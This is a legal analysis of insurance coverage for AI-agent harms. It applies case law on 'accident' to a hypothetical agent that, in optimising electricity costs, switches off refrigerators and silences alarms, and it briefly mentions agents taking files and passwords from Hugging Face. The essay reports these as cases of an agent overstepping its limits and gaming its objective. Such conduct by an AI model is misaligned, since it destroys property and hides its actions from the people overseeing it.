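The directive generally forbids member states from setting stricter or looser rules, but it lets them remove the development risk defence in some circumstances. Finland has long excluded the defence and will continue to do so. Germany is keeping it, except for products of genetic engineering, and Hungary limits it for medicines. Finland and Sweden have also proposed to drop the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive permits this and expect that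 courts will have to decide. If the Finnish version survives, a patient in Helsinki will be able to bring a claim over an agent more easily than a patient in Berlin could over the same agent.

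## How do insurance contracts decide what is an accident?

If Ashby wins its claim, the $2 million will probably have to come from an insurer, which will owe it only if the loss was an accident. Judges in different American states disagree about how to decide that, even when the policies use the same wording.

### Why insurers cover only chance losses

An insurer collects premiums from many policyholders and pays the few who suffer a loss. This stops working if policyholders can choose to have a loss. A company that could wreck a neighbour's building on purpose and have its insurer pay would have little reason not to, and everyone else's premiums would rise. The principle of fortuity prevents this by limiting cover to chance losses. California has codified part of this principle in section 533 of its Insurance Code, under which an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the policyholder's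 wilful act.

A loss can be predictable and still happen by chance. A motor insurer knows roughly how many of its customers will crash next year, and sets its prices accordingly. In *Lamar Homes, Inc. v. Mid-Continent Casualty Company* (2007), Justice Medina wrote for the Supreme Court of Texas that insurers usually price and sell policies based on foreseeable risks, so a rule that foreseeable harm is never accidental would undermine most insurance. A finding that Corvane should have foreseen the silenced alarms could therefore make it liable to Ashby and still leave the loss covered.

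### The wording of the standard policy

Most American businesses buy general liability insurance on a form drafted by the Insurance Services Office, an industry body. *New York's Approach to Faulty Work and the Term "Occurrence"* (Hauser, 2020) sets out its main terms. The insurer covers damages that the policyholder legally owes for bodily injury or property damage caused by an "occurrence". The form defines an occurrence as "an accident, including continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same ...", but it does not define "accident". A separate clause excludes injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured".

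Property damage means physical injury to tangible property, or loss of its use. Spoiled medicines qualify, but the files and passwords that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face probably would not, because the standard form has long treated electronic data as intangible. An insurer could reject a claim like Hugging Face's on that ground without considering whether the harm was an accident.

The words about repeated exposure deal with slow damage. Until 1966 the standard policy covered injury "caused by accident", which could be read to cover only sudden events. Judge Kaye (1993), in *Continental Casualty Co. v. Rapid-American Corp.*, explains that the industry switched to "occurrence" to make clear that the policy also covered gradual losses that nobody intended. It therefore doesn't matter that Ashby's medicines took all night to get warm.

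In the 1973 version of the form, the phrase "expected or intended" was part of the definition of an occurrence. In 1986 the drafters moved it to an exclusion, though according to the industry guide that Hauser cites, they did not mean to change the need for fortuity. The move left the word "accident" in the main promise with nothing to indicate whose standpoint applied. It also affects the burden of proof, because a policyholder must generally show that a claim falls within the main promise, while the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. Corvane therefore has the burden if a court considers Corvane's expectations as part of the meaning of "accident", and the insurer has it if the court considers them under the exclusion.

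The policyholder has to prove much less when the dispute is about the duty to defend. In California the policyholder only has to show that the claim may be covered, and the insurer has to prove that it cannot be. Kaye quotes an earlier description of a policy with this duty as "litigation insurance". For a developer facing years of argument over its training records, having the insurer pay its lawyers could be worth nearly as much as having the insurer pay the judgment.

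### Must the act be accidental, or only the result?

Most accidents begin with something a person did on purpose. For example, a cook might heat oil on purpose and accidentally burn down the kitchen. So courts have had to decide whether an accident requires an accidental act or only an accidental result.

In *Landress v. Phoenix Mutual Life Insurance Co.* (1934), a man had died of sunstroke after playing golf, and his policies paid for death by "accidental means". The US Supreme Court refused his widow's claim. It reasoned that even if the death was an accidental result, the means were not accidental, because he had chosen to play in the sun and nothing unforeseen had happened on the course. Justice Benjamin Cardozo dissented. He thought that if people would ordinarily call the death an accident, the man had died by accidental means. He warned that trying to separate accidental results from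 accidental means would plunge the law into a "Serbonian Bog", a swamp in Milton's *Paradise Lost* that swallowed whole armies.

Many American courts later adopted Cardozo's view of accident policies, but a similar disagreement continues in liability insurance. Corvane deliberately trained and sold its agent, and Millgate deliberately installed it. Both companies are probably covered if only the result has to be accidental, but neither is covered if a deliberate act rules out an accident.

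Courts must also decide whose expectations count, and they have sometimes combined this question with the one about acts and results. The definition of an occurrence used to include the words "neither expected nor intended from the standpoint of the insured". Some judges took these words to mean that any unexpected injury was an accident. Others treated them as a further condition, so that the event also had to be accidental.

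A court that judges an accident from the policyholder's standpoint might ask either what the company actually expected (a subjective standard) or what a reasonable company would have expected (an objective standard). Law360's *How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* (2025), an article about people who allegedly lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots, predicts that this choice will matter for AI. Under an objective standard, a developer's training methods and safeguards could show that it should have expected the injury. Under a subjective standard, an insurer might need stronger proof. Under either standard, the developer is likely to claim that its training records are confidential.

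The subjective standard fits liability insurance better because, under an objective standard, a finding of negligence would often be enough to show that the insured company "expected" the harm. Hauser argues that New York should adopt the subjective standard for faulty building work.

### California: a deliberate act and something more

In November 2003 Craig Reid hit and kicked Jonathan Delgado, who was 17. Delgado sued, alleging among other things that Reid had carelessly and wrongly believed he was defending himself. Reid's homeowner's policy covered accidents, and his insurer refused to defend him. Reid and Delgado then settled for a judgment of $150,000. Reid paid $25,000 of it and transferred his rights against the insurer to Delgado.

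In *Delgado v. Interinsurance Exchange* (2009), Delgado argued that Reid's attack on him was an accident from the victim's point of view, much as the House of Lords had reasoned about the schoolmaster in *Trim*. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument because it would also make arson, robbery and premeditated murder accidents. Liability insurance protects the policyholder, so the court looked at what Reid, the policyholder, did. He had meant to hit Delgado, and his mistaken reason for doing so did not make the blows accidental.

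A deliberate act can still lead to an accident in California if an "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" then produces the damage. In an example the court borrowed from an earlier case, a driver speeds on purpose and carelessly hits another car. The collision is an accident because the driver did not intend it. The unforeseen event has to come after the policyholder's act, so Delgado could not rely on whatever had provoked Reid. *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), the Delaware ruling on Meta's liability insurance, turned this reasoning into a two-step test under California law.

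The test is hard to apply because the answer depends on how a judge describes the policyholder's act. In 2008 a California appeals court held that it could be an accident when a man threw someone into a swimming pool and misjudged the throw, so that the victim landed on a concrete step. After *Delgado*, another appeals court decided that an unintended injury was not enough by itself to make an act an accident. In *Ghukasian v. Aegis Security* (2022), a homeowner had contractors clear trees from land that she wrongly believed was hers. The court found no accident, because the contractors had cut down the trees they meant to. The answer might have been different if a worker had dropped equipment on a neighbour's tree.

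These decisions favour policyholders who carry out an act badly over those who misunderstand the situation. Millgate's insurer would say Millgate misunderstood the situation, because Millgate deliberately gave software control of the power and was wrong about what the software would do with it. Millgate would answer that the silencing of the alarms was a new event, like the speeding driver's collision.

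### Texas and New York: did the policyholder expect the harm?

Texas courts pay more attention to the result. In *Lamar Homes*, a couple sued the builder of their new house after foundation problems cracked its walls and stone veneer. The builder's insurer argued that bad building work foreseeably damages the building and so cannot be an accident. Justice Medina, writing for six of the nine justices, held that a deliberate act done carelessly is an accident if the harm was neither intended nor expected, meaning that the result would have been different if the policyholder had done the job properly.

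Under Texas law, harm is not accidental if it was highly probable whether or not the policyholder was careful. A company that drains a pond, for example, will kill the fish however skilfully it works. Texas law does not treat intentional torts as accidents either, even when their effects were unexpected. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent may avoid the rule against recovering purely financial loss in negligence by claiming an intentional tort, but that claim could also leave a small developer without insurance coverage, and therefore without the money to pay the victim.

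New York courts are even more generous to companies that knew about a danger. The policyholder in *Rapid-American* had inherited the liabilities of Philip Carey, a manufacturer of asbestos products. It was being sued over injuries and deaths among electricians, carpenters and others who had worked around those products. The insurer refused to defend the suits, pointing out that juries in other cases had punished another successor of Philip Carey for its reckless or wilful conduct. Judge Kaye held that those verdicts did not bind Rapid-American, which had taken no part in the trials. She added that a person can take a calculated risk without expecting an accident, and that people often buy insurance for that reason.

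New York courts applied the same reasoning to the chemical company Union Carbide in 2012. The company knew that asbestos could injure people and that those people could sue, but this did not show that it expected the damage. New York courts also ask what the policyholder knew when it acted, so what it learns after the harm does not turn an accident into an expected loss.

This rule lets a company insure itself against a danger it has chosen to accept, which may weaken its reasons to be careful. But without the rule, victims would lose access to insurance money in the cases where the company's records showed the most awareness of risk. Insurers can also protect themselves by asking about known dangers before they set a price.

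New York law on faulty equipment would probably help Millgate as well. Hauser discusses a 2018 case in which an engineering company, Black & Veatch, supplied pollution-control reactors to a power plant. A subcontractor had made defective internal parts, the reactors cracked, and correcting the problems cost more than $200 million. A federal appeals court applying New York law held that the subcontractor's bad work could be an occurrence. Millgate is in a similar position because another firm built the agent it installed. But the leading decision by New York's own intermediate courts had held that faulty work was not an occurrence, and the Ohio Supreme Court reached the same conclusion later in 2018.

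### "Deliberate acts" at a bar in Aberdeen

British judges interpret the wording of the particular policy rather than a national standard form. In the leading recent case, *Burnett or Grant v International Insurance Company of Hanover Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court decided what an insurer meant by "deliberate acts".

In August 2013 door stewards removed Craig Grant from a bar in Aberdeen. An altercation followed in which a steward, Jonas Marcius, held Grant by the neck for up to three minutes, and Grant died. A jury convicted Marcius of assault but not of causing the death, and the trial judge accepted that his actions were "badly executed, not badly motivated". Marcius's employer, Prospect Security, went into liquidation, so Grant's widow claimed directly against its insurer.

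The policy covered liability for accidental injury. The court followed *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* and considered whether the injury was accidental from the employer's perspective. The insurer relied on an exclusion for "deliberate acts", which it said included reckless ones. The court held that an act was deliberate under the exclusion only if the person meant to cause injury. Recklessness is a different state of mind, and excluding it would have removed much of the cover from a firm whose business was supplying door stewards. No court had found that Marcius intended to injure Grant, so the insurer had to pay.

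Prospect's policy excluded deliberate acts by the company or by any director, partner or employee, so the intentions of its steward, Marcius, were relevant. If he had meant to injure Grant, the insurer could have refused to pay, even though Prospect's directors knew nothing about it. An AI agent is not a director, partner or employee, so an insurer that wanted to exclude an agent's purposeful acts would need a clause that covered them. Some insurers have begun to write AI exclusions.

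### An employee's crime as the employer's accident

*Liberty Surplus Insurance Corp. v. Ledesma & Meyer Construction Co.* (2018) is the most useful precedent for a company whose agent does something harmful on purpose.

Ledesma & Meyer managed a building project at a middle school in San Bernardino, California. In 2003 it hired Darold Hecht as an assistant superintendent and assigned him to the school. In 2010 a 13-year-old student sued, alleging that Hecht had sexually abused her and that the company had been negligent in hiring, retaining and supervising him. The company's insurer, Liberty, paid for its defence but reserved the right to dispute cover. Liberty then asked a federal court to declare that it owed nothing.

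The federal trial judge agreed with Liberty. The judge reasoned that hiring and supervising someone are intentional acts, and that they do not become accidents just because the employer did not want the harm. The judge also found these acts too remote from the injury, which Hecht had caused. Ledesma & Meyer appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court whether a suit of this kind alleged an "occurrence".

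The California court said that it did. The student was suing the company over its own negligence, so the court considered the events from the company's standpoint. Hecht's conduct was wilful, and no insurer could have covered him for it, but that did not decide whether his employer was covered. The court relied on an earlier case about a Little League coach who had abused a boy at the home of the coach's mother. His intentional acts did not deprive her of cover for her own alleged failure to prevent them.

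On remoteness, the court applied the ordinary tort rule that a careless employer can be a cause of an employee's crime if its carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. The company had hired Hecht deliberately, but from its point of view the abuse could be the "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that *Delgado* requires. The judges acknowledged that employers need a reason to guard against abuse, but thought the threat of being sued would still give them one. In October 2018 the federal appeals court reversed the earlier ruling for Liberty (Mealey's, 2018).

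Justice Goodwin Liu agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning. The majority repeated *Delgado*'s statement that "accident" refers to the policyholder's conduct. Liu pointed out that the company hired Hecht deliberately, and that the accident, from its standpoint, was the abuse and the injury. He also criticised the rule that courts must ignore events before the policyholder's act. If a passenger spills coffee on a driver, who then hits the accelerator and crashes, the spill is clearly relevant to whether the crash was an accident. Liu's account is clearer, and it would help in cases about AI agents, because a court could accept that a company deployed an agent deliberately and still call what the agent did an accident.

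### Is the agent like Hecht, or like a machine?

Lawyers for policyholders have already compared AI systems to employees. SDV Law's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* argues that harm from an AI system would usually be unexpected from the standpoint of the company that deployed it, and compares such harm to cases in which a business failed to supervise or guard against someone who then did wrong on purpose. This view favors the firm's clients, but the Law360 article, from a firm that represents insurers, also treats injuries from most general-purpose chatbots as neither expected nor intended by their providers.

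The comparison works fairly well for Millgate, which chose the agent, gave it a job and failed to limit or supervise it. Ashby would sue over those failures. One difference is that Hecht's crimes had nothing to do with managing a building site, whereas the agent was cutting energy costs, as Millgate had asked. An insurer could argue that this makes the agent's conduct less "independent". But if Millgate had given the same task to a caretaker, who unplugged a tenant's refrigerator and disconnected the alarm so that no one would plug it back in, the caretaker would also have been trying to do the job, and Millgate would still have had no reason to expect those actions.

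It works less well for Corvane because an employer does not create an employee's character, whereas Corvane's training produced the disposition that led the agent to silence the alarms. For that reason, the agent's choice could not excuse Corvane in negligence as a superseding cause, and Corvane's insurer would use the same fact to argue that nothing independent had happened. But "independent" cannot mean unconnected with the policyholder's carelessness. If it did, *Ledesma* would have been decided the other way, because the student's claim depended on a connection between the hiring and the abuse.

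Corvane may do better to accept that its agent is a machine. In *Geddes & Smith v. St. Paul Mercury* (1959), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier of aluminium doors was covered when its doors unexpectedly failed after installation. In *Hogan v. Midland National* (1970), a manufacturer had sold a saw that cut timber to the wrong size. The court allowed cover for boards that came out too narrow, but not for boards that the customer had deliberately cut too wide to compensate. Neither company lost its cover because it had sold its product on purpose.

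Corvane's insurer would reply that the doors and the saw failed at their jobs, while the agent did its job well. The strength of this reply depends on how the agent came to behave as it did. If Corvane scored the agent only on the size of the electricity bill, the agent was pursuing the target Corvane chose, and the insurer can say that the objective "occurred as intended". If Corvane tried to teach the agent to keep stores cold and it instead learned to avoid alarms, Corvane has a good answer, because it never intended that objective. The original facts fall between these two cases, since Corvane intended the target but not the silencing of the alarms. So a developer whose training went wrong may have better cover in California than one whose training succeeded on a badly chosen target.

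### The cold store under each test

The agent's own purpose does not trigger the standard exclusion, which applies to harm expected or intended "from the standpoint of the insured". Under the standard form, the insured includes the company and, for their work, people such as its directors and employees, but not software. Even if a court attributed the agent's aims to Millgate, the agent aimed to save electricity, and the exclusion depends on whether the damage to the medicines was expected or intended.

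The agent's actions can still be evidence of what people knew. If it sent Millgate nightly reports listing the alarms it had silenced, and a manager read them and did nothing, the insurer would have a much better case.

The answers in the table are predictions for a case in which Ashby sues for negligence, the agent used harmful means to pursue a legitimate target, and nobody at Millgate knew the agent could silence alarms. They cover only whether the loss was accidental, and other terms of a policy could still defeat the claim.

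| Test | Millgate | Corvane, if nobody there knew | Corvane, if its engineers had seen it in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: was there an unforeseen event after the deliberate act? | Probably an accident | Uncertain; depends on whether silencing the alarms counts as a new event | Probably not an accident |
| Texas: did the policyholder intend or expect the harm? | Accident | Accident | Probably an accident, unless the loss was highly probable even with careful work |
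| New York: did the policyholder expect the harm, or only risk it? | Accident | Accident | Probably an accident, as a calculated risk |
| UK, on wording like Prospect's: did anyone named in the exclusion mean to cause damage? | Accident | Accident | Probably an accident |

Corvane's knowledge matters most in California. In *Navigators v. Moorefield* (2016), a contractor installed flooring on concrete it knew was giving off moisture, though it underestimated the danger. The court held that the resulting damage was not an accident, because the contractor had known about the risk. Corvane would be in much the same position if its engineers had watched the agent silence alarms and the company had sold the agent anyway.

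The same test results could also cause problems in Britain, where the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to give its insurer a fair presentation of the risk before buying a policy. If Corvane had not disclosed what its engineers saw, the insurer might be able to reduce or refuse payment, even if the loss was an accident.

A developer's knowledge is also harder to classify than a landlord's, because the developer sells to many customers. Suppose each of 200 buildings had a 4% chance each year of losing its refrigerated stock. A landlord with one building would reasonably expect to get through the year without a loss. Corvane, if it knew the figure, would expect about eight losses, with roughly a one in 3,500 chance of none, but it would not know which buildings would be affected. An insurer could say that Corvane expected the damage in every ordinary sense of the word. Corvane could answer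 that it did not expect this particular loss at Ashby's cold store, and that the maker of almost any product sold in large numbers can predict that some customers will be hurt.

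## Is harm an accident if the system was built to maximise what caused it?

Corvane's cover is most doubtful in California, where harm that follows a deliberate act is an accident only if something unforeseen happened in between. The most important recent case to apply that rule is *Hartford v. Instagram*. Thousands of claimants say that Meta designed its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, to hold children's attention and that the children became addicted or ill. The Delaware Superior Court held on 27 February 2026 that Meta's insurers did not have to pay for its defence, because what the claimants alleged was not an accident.

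The claimants allege that Meta chose engagement as the target for its recommendation algorithms, and that the algorithms pursued it effectively and harmed children on a very large scale. The claimants also object to features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which have no goal of their own, so the case is only partly about goal-directed systems. It is still a good guide to how an insurer would argue about one.

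### The suits and the policies

When Judge Sheldon Rennie ruled, the suits consisted of about 3,400 complaints by individuals, about 1,700 by school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states. Most were before two California courts, one federal and one state. The individuals wanted compensation for harms such as addiction, depression and self-harm. The school districts and states wanted to recover what they had spent on a crisis in young people's mental health.

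Meta asked its liability insurers to pay its lawyers. Hartford had first insured the company in 2004, and firms in the Chubb group had insured it from 2007 to 2016 and again from 2020 to 2023. The insurers refused most of the claims but agreed to defend some of the individual ones, reserving the right to dispute cover. In November 2024 Hartford sued in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, asking the court to declare that it had no duty to defend Meta. Chubb asked for the same declaration and brought in other insurers. The parties agreed that California law determined what "accident" meant.

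Meta wanted Rennie to wait until the California suits were over. Under California law, a court must postpone a coverage dispute if resolving it would mean deciding facts also at issue in the underlying suits. Otherwise an insurer could try to prove that its customer had acted deliberately while the customer was fighting the same accusation elsewhere, which Meta called a "two-front war".

Rennie refused to wait because he didn't intend to decide any facts. He would ask only whether the events alleged in the complaints could amount to an accident. He wrote that Meta's actual intent "remains fully unresolved".

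Reading only the complaints usually favours the policyholder, who has to show only that a claim may be covered. In California, an insurer that must defend part of a suit must generally defend all of it, so Meta needed only one allegation of an accident in each suit.

### Deliberate design

Meta relied on the negligence claims made by each group of claimants. A company that should have known its product would hurt people did not necessarily mean to hurt them, and Meta argued that unintended harm was accidental. The insurers answered that whether Meta intended the harm did not matter, because it had intentionally built the features that, according to the complaints, caused the harm.

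Rennie agreed with the insurers. He held that since *Delgado*, the case about the man who hit a teenager, an unintended injury has not been enough to make an event an accident in California. The complaint must describe conduct that was itself inadvertent, and calling deliberate conduct negligent does not meet that requirement.

He relied on three cases about companies whose products had allegedly contributed to many deaths or injuries. In *Travelers v. Actavis* (2017), local governments accused opioid manufacturers of a deceptive marketing campaign to increase sales, and a California appeals court held that nobody runs such a campaign by accident. In *AIU v. McKesson* (2024), a federal appeals court reached the same result for a drug distributor, because the complaints described nothing the company could plausibly have done inadvertently. In *James River v. SureFire* (2025), a maker of gun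 accessories faced negligence claims after a mass shooting. A federal trial judge found that the claims were about the company's marketing decisions, and that nobody had alleged a mistake such as a misprint in an advertisement.

Rennie also cited a homeowner who had speculated, without evidence, that a slip of the chainsaw might have damaged a neighbour's trees. Meta needed to point to something like the misprint or the slip, and Rennie found that it had not.

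These three precedents support the ruling less firmly than their number suggests. Only *Actavis* came from a California state court, and *SureFire* was under appeal when Rennie relied on it. All three concerned how a company marketed or distributed a product, whereas the claims against Meta concern how the product works. Meta had cited *Geddes*, in which the California Supreme Court held that a supplier was insured when its aluminium doors failed, but Rennie did not discuss that case in his analysis.

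Some claimants had also alleged that Meta carelessly misled users and parents about the risks. Rennie treated these allegations as claims of misrepresentation, which California courts do not regard as accidents, and thought they were inseparable from the deliberate design. But failing to warn someone can easily be an oversight, and Rennie added in a footnote that it might provide a separate basis for negligence. Meta had not argued the two points separately, he noted, but the next company in its position presumably will.

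### Purpose without intent

In footnote 182, Rennie acknowledged a difficulty. California courts say that a policyholder's subjective intent is irrelevant, but they decide whether its conduct was deliberate by looking at the conduct's purpose. He suggested that purpose is something like a company's "undeniable, high-level motive", such as selling guns, selling drugs or cutting trees, while intent covers the details of how and why the company pursued it. The claimants alleged that Meta's purpose was to maximise engagement, so on their account its design choices were deliberate, whatever Meta hoped or feared would follow.

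This makes the cases more consistent but doesn't help much in telling them apart, because almost every company has a high-level purpose and designs its products to serve it. A carmaker designs cars to sell them. If that were enough to rule out an accident, the carmaker would have no cover when badly designed brakes failed. For manufacturers to have any cover for their designs under the ruling, the second step of the test has to distinguish Meta from the carmaker.

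### Was anything unforeseen?

At the second step, a court asks whether an independent and unforeseen event produced the harm. Meta said it had not anticipated injuries such as eating disorders and self-harm, and that other people had written the posts that caused the harm.

On the injuries, Rennie cited *State Farm v. Frake* (2011), in which a man deliberately struck another in the groin and injured a testicle. He had not meant to cause that injury, but it was entirely foreseeable that the blow would do some harm. Rennie also quoted *McKesson*, where the judges thought it "simply not credible" that the distributor's methods had led to addiction and death by chance. Rennie concluded that, on the facts alleged, it was not "mere fortuity" that children became addicted to platforms designed to maximise their engagement, or suffered the other harms in the complaints.

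On the posts, Meta relied on *Ledesma*, in which an employee's sexual abuse of a student could be an accident from the standpoint of his employer, a construction company. Rennie thought *McKesson* was closer. In that case the distributor blamed doctors, pharmacists and users, and the court called their actions "functionally inevitable". The distinction seems sound. A construction company does not need its staff to commit crimes, but Meta's platforms depend on some people posting and others looking, and the claimants say its algorithms choose what each child sees.

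Rennie's treatment of foreseeability is harder to defend. The test is whether something unforeseen happened, but he mostly asked whether the harm was foreseeable. As the Texas court warned in *Lamar Homes*, most insurance would be worth little if foreseeable harm could never be accidental. The speeding driver in *Delgado* has an accident even though drivers know that speeding causes crashes.

Meta had made a related argument, citing a California asbestos case that distinguished between knowing that a product might hurt people and knowing that it was practically certain to. Rennie recorded this argument but did not answer it directly. New York courts accept much the same argument, so Meta might have done better there.

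The ruling is easiest to defend if later courts limit it to harm that was nearly inevitable or that was itself what the company was maximising. A child who can't stop using an app is a highly engaged user, which is what Meta was allegedly aiming for. An eating disorder is further from that aim.

### The KGM verdict and the appeal

Less than a month after the ruling, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of the individual suits to reach trial. The claimant was a 20-year-old woman, known in court papers as KGM, who had used social media compulsively as a child. On 25 March the jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed and run their platforms and had failed to warn users of the danger to minors. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media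 harms trial* (2026).

Meta had already asked Rennie to reconsider, and it now argued that the verdict showed a reasonable jury could regard its conduct as accidental. He refused on 13 May, in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). He wrote that a company can be liable for negligence in California without being covered by a policy for accidents. He took no position on whether the jurors had thought Meta's conduct accidental. They had decided on the evidence, but testimony from a trial in 2026 came too late to affect the insurers' duty to defend. That duty depended on what the complaints alleged and what the insurers could have known when Meta first asked them to pay.

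Meta also complained that Rennie had treated it as admitting to deliberately designing its platforms to maximise engagement. He replied that he had made no such finding and had considered only the claimants' allegations. One sentence of the February opinion reads as though Meta had conceded more than that, and its lawyers may raise this on appeal.

The verdict was awkward for Meta to rely on. The Standard reported that the jurors awarded punitive damages because they found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. In any case, California does not let insurers pay punitive damages.

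Rennie entered a final judgment on the duty to defend so that Meta could appeal immediately. Meta appealed on 11 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). No decision from the Delaware Supreme Court had been reported by early December.

The underlying litigation has meanwhile become more expensive. In August Meta agreed to pay 48 states up to $18 billion over ten years, if a court approves, but it still faces the suits by individuals and school districts (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States*). The KGM trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta and YouTube have appealed. Jury selection for a second trial of individual claims was due to begin on 28 October (Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta and Snap Face Major Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction*).

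Rennie ruled only on the duty to defend. His decision does not establish that Meta acted deliberately, and it leaves open whether the insurers must contribute to judgments and settlements. In California, an insurer with no duty to defend a suit normally has no duty to indemnify either, so the law professor Eric Goldman expects Meta to bear any damages as well as defence costs of tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars (Goldman, in *Catching Up on Some Social Media Addiction Rulings*).

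A California judge may soon consider the same question. Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* reports that Google, which owns YouTube, has won the right to litigate its own insurance cover for the social media suits in California rather than Delaware. A California appeal decision in that dispute would carry more weight on California law than any Delaware ruling.

### How much cover would be left?

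Lawyers for policyholders think the reasoning could reach far beyond social media. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, point out that companies always design their products on purpose. If that makes the design process a deliberate act, a company could lose its cover for harm that it caused through careless design and never intended. And if the product achieves its commercial goal, an insurer can describe almost any side effect as a foreseeable result of the business plan.

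In Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026), Tae Andrews, another policyholder lawyer, described the ruling as part of a Delaware trend of "hollowing out" the duty to defend. A company that loses this cover may have nothing to replace it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that other business policies often exclude whatever a general liability policy would normally cover.

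The insurers answer that "negligent" and "accidental" have never meant the same thing. They say a company still has cover when someone makes a slip or something unforeseen intervenes, but that the complaints against Meta described neither. They also argued that a court should settle the duty to defend early, because an insurer that waits for the underlying suits to finish may spend years paying for a defence it never owed. Rennie agreed that an insurer in that position is entitled to a "prompt exit".

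The critics are right that the first step of the test would cover nearly every claim about a design, but they may be too pessimistic about the second. A ladder that collapses under someone has failed to do what its maker designed it to do, whereas Meta's platforms, as the claimants describe them, harmed children by doing what Meta designed them to do. A court could therefore accept everything Rennie decided about Meta and still find that the ladder's collapse was an accident. Malone and O'Neill themselves think later courts may limit the ruling to its unusual facts.

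### The ruling applied to the cold store

If harm may count as an accident when it is caused by a design's failure but not by its success, Corvane's cover depends on what Corvane was trying to build.

The ruling fits best if Corvane scored its agent only on the electricity bill. Refrigerators use electricity, so an agent scored on nothing else will switch them off when it can. Corvane's insurer could apply Rennie's reasoning about engagement to electricity. Corvane could reply that the link between the goal and the harm is weaker than in Meta's case, because most ways of saving electricity hurt nobody.

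Corvane would have a better reply if it had left store temperature out of the score by mistake, for example if an engineer had written a penalty for warm stores and a typing error had set it to zero. That would be very close to the misprint in *SureFire*. OpenAI researchers reported a real case in 2019 in which nobody had chosen the harmful target. A bug reversed the sign of a reward, and while the researchers slept, a language model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had been told to mark down.

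The ruling applies less well to the original facts, where the agent took harmful steps towards a legitimate target. Corvane wanted lower bills in buildings that still worked, and nobody there chose to have the alarms silenced. The insurer would call the silencing "functionally inevitable", like the prescriptions in *McKesson*. But a drug distributor makes its money when doctors prescribe and patients take the drugs, whereas Corvane makes nothing when its agent silences an alarm and would probably sell more agents if none ever did. In this respect the agent is more like the employee in *Ledesma*.

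The insurer's argument gets stronger as evidence accumulates that agents get round restrictions. Ashby would use that evidence to show that Corvane should have foreseen the loss, and Corvane's insurer would then use it to show that the loss was not unforeseen. If a court followed Rennie in asking what was foreseeable rather than what Corvane actually foresaw, the finding that won Ashby its negligence claim could also leave Corvane without insurance cover for it.

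The ruling applies least well if Corvane penalised the agent for warm stores and the agent learned to avoid alarms instead. In that case, Corvane wanted the agent to keep the medicines cold, and it did the opposite, much as the ladder did. Chance also affects which target a system learns, so the loss is fortuitous in a fairly ordinary sense.

The insurer's best precedent would be *Ghukasian*, in which a homeowner had trees cut down on land she wrongly thought was hers. Corvane deliberately sold the agent and was mistaken only about what it had learned, and in California a mistaken belief does not turn a deliberate act into an accident. The cases differ because the homeowner's contractors did the job she ordered, while Corvane's agent did not do the job Corvane had tried to train it to do.

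None of these answers is certain, because footnote 182 gives judges no rule for how broadly to describe a company's purpose. A judge who describes Corvane's purpose as "to keep medicines cold at the lowest cost" will probably find an accident in the case of the mislearned target, but a judge who describes it as "to sell software that runs buildings" may not find an accident in any of the three cases.

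### Two complaints about the same night

Because the duty to defend depends largely on the complaint, Ashby's lawyers would have some control over whether Corvane's insurer had to pay for its defence. They might allege that Corvane built an agent to cut electricity use whatever the consequences, knew it would treat alarms as obstacles, and sold it anyway. Those allegations could support punitive damages, but they would also give the insurer a strong argument under the Meta ruling for refusing to defend Corvane.

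They might instead write that Corvane's engineers overlooked that nobody could switch off the alarms in the training buildings, and so did not notice that the agent was learning to avoid alarms. Because this complaint describes an oversight and an unexpected result, the insurer would find it much harder to refuse a defence. Adding "negligently" to the first version would not help Corvane, since Rennie looked past such labels to the facts alleged.

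If Corvane is a small company, Ashby has good reason to prefer the second version, because the insurer may be the only party with $2 million. The claimants against Meta had less reason to worry about whether the company could pay, and *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* (Recamara, 2026) explains why they also had a reason to emphasise deliberate design. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but generally not from claims about how they designed the product. The allegations that helped the claimants get past Section 230 also helped the insurers avoid paying. Ashby would not have that reason to emphasise design, because a claim about an agent switching off a refrigerator does not involve user posts.

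Ashby's lawyers may not know which version is true when they file, because Corvane has the training records. They can plead both, and an insurer that must defend against one will generally have to defend against the other.

Facts that the insurer knows when it receives the claim count alongside the complaint, so Corvane could also influence the outcome by sending it the records that show the training mistake. It would have to send them early, because Rennie refused to consider what Meta supplied after the insurers had denied cover. But the same records could help Ashby prove that Corvane's engineers were careless.

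## How are insurers rewriting their policies for AI agents?

Corvane and its insurer would be arguing about training records because the standard liability policy has no clause about AI. An insurer that doesn't want to pay for an agent's actions has to rely on terms written for other risks, and the most useful of these is "accident." During 2026 insurers began adding clauses that refer to AI directly, and many of these apply whether or not the loss was an accident.

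### Silent cover

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither expressly includes nor expressly excludes a risk. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, summarises an industry report that found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in policies not designed for the technology. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, produced the report with co-authors who included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. AIUC gains if people think the old policies are inadequate, but the figure is plausible because policies written for AI are so new.

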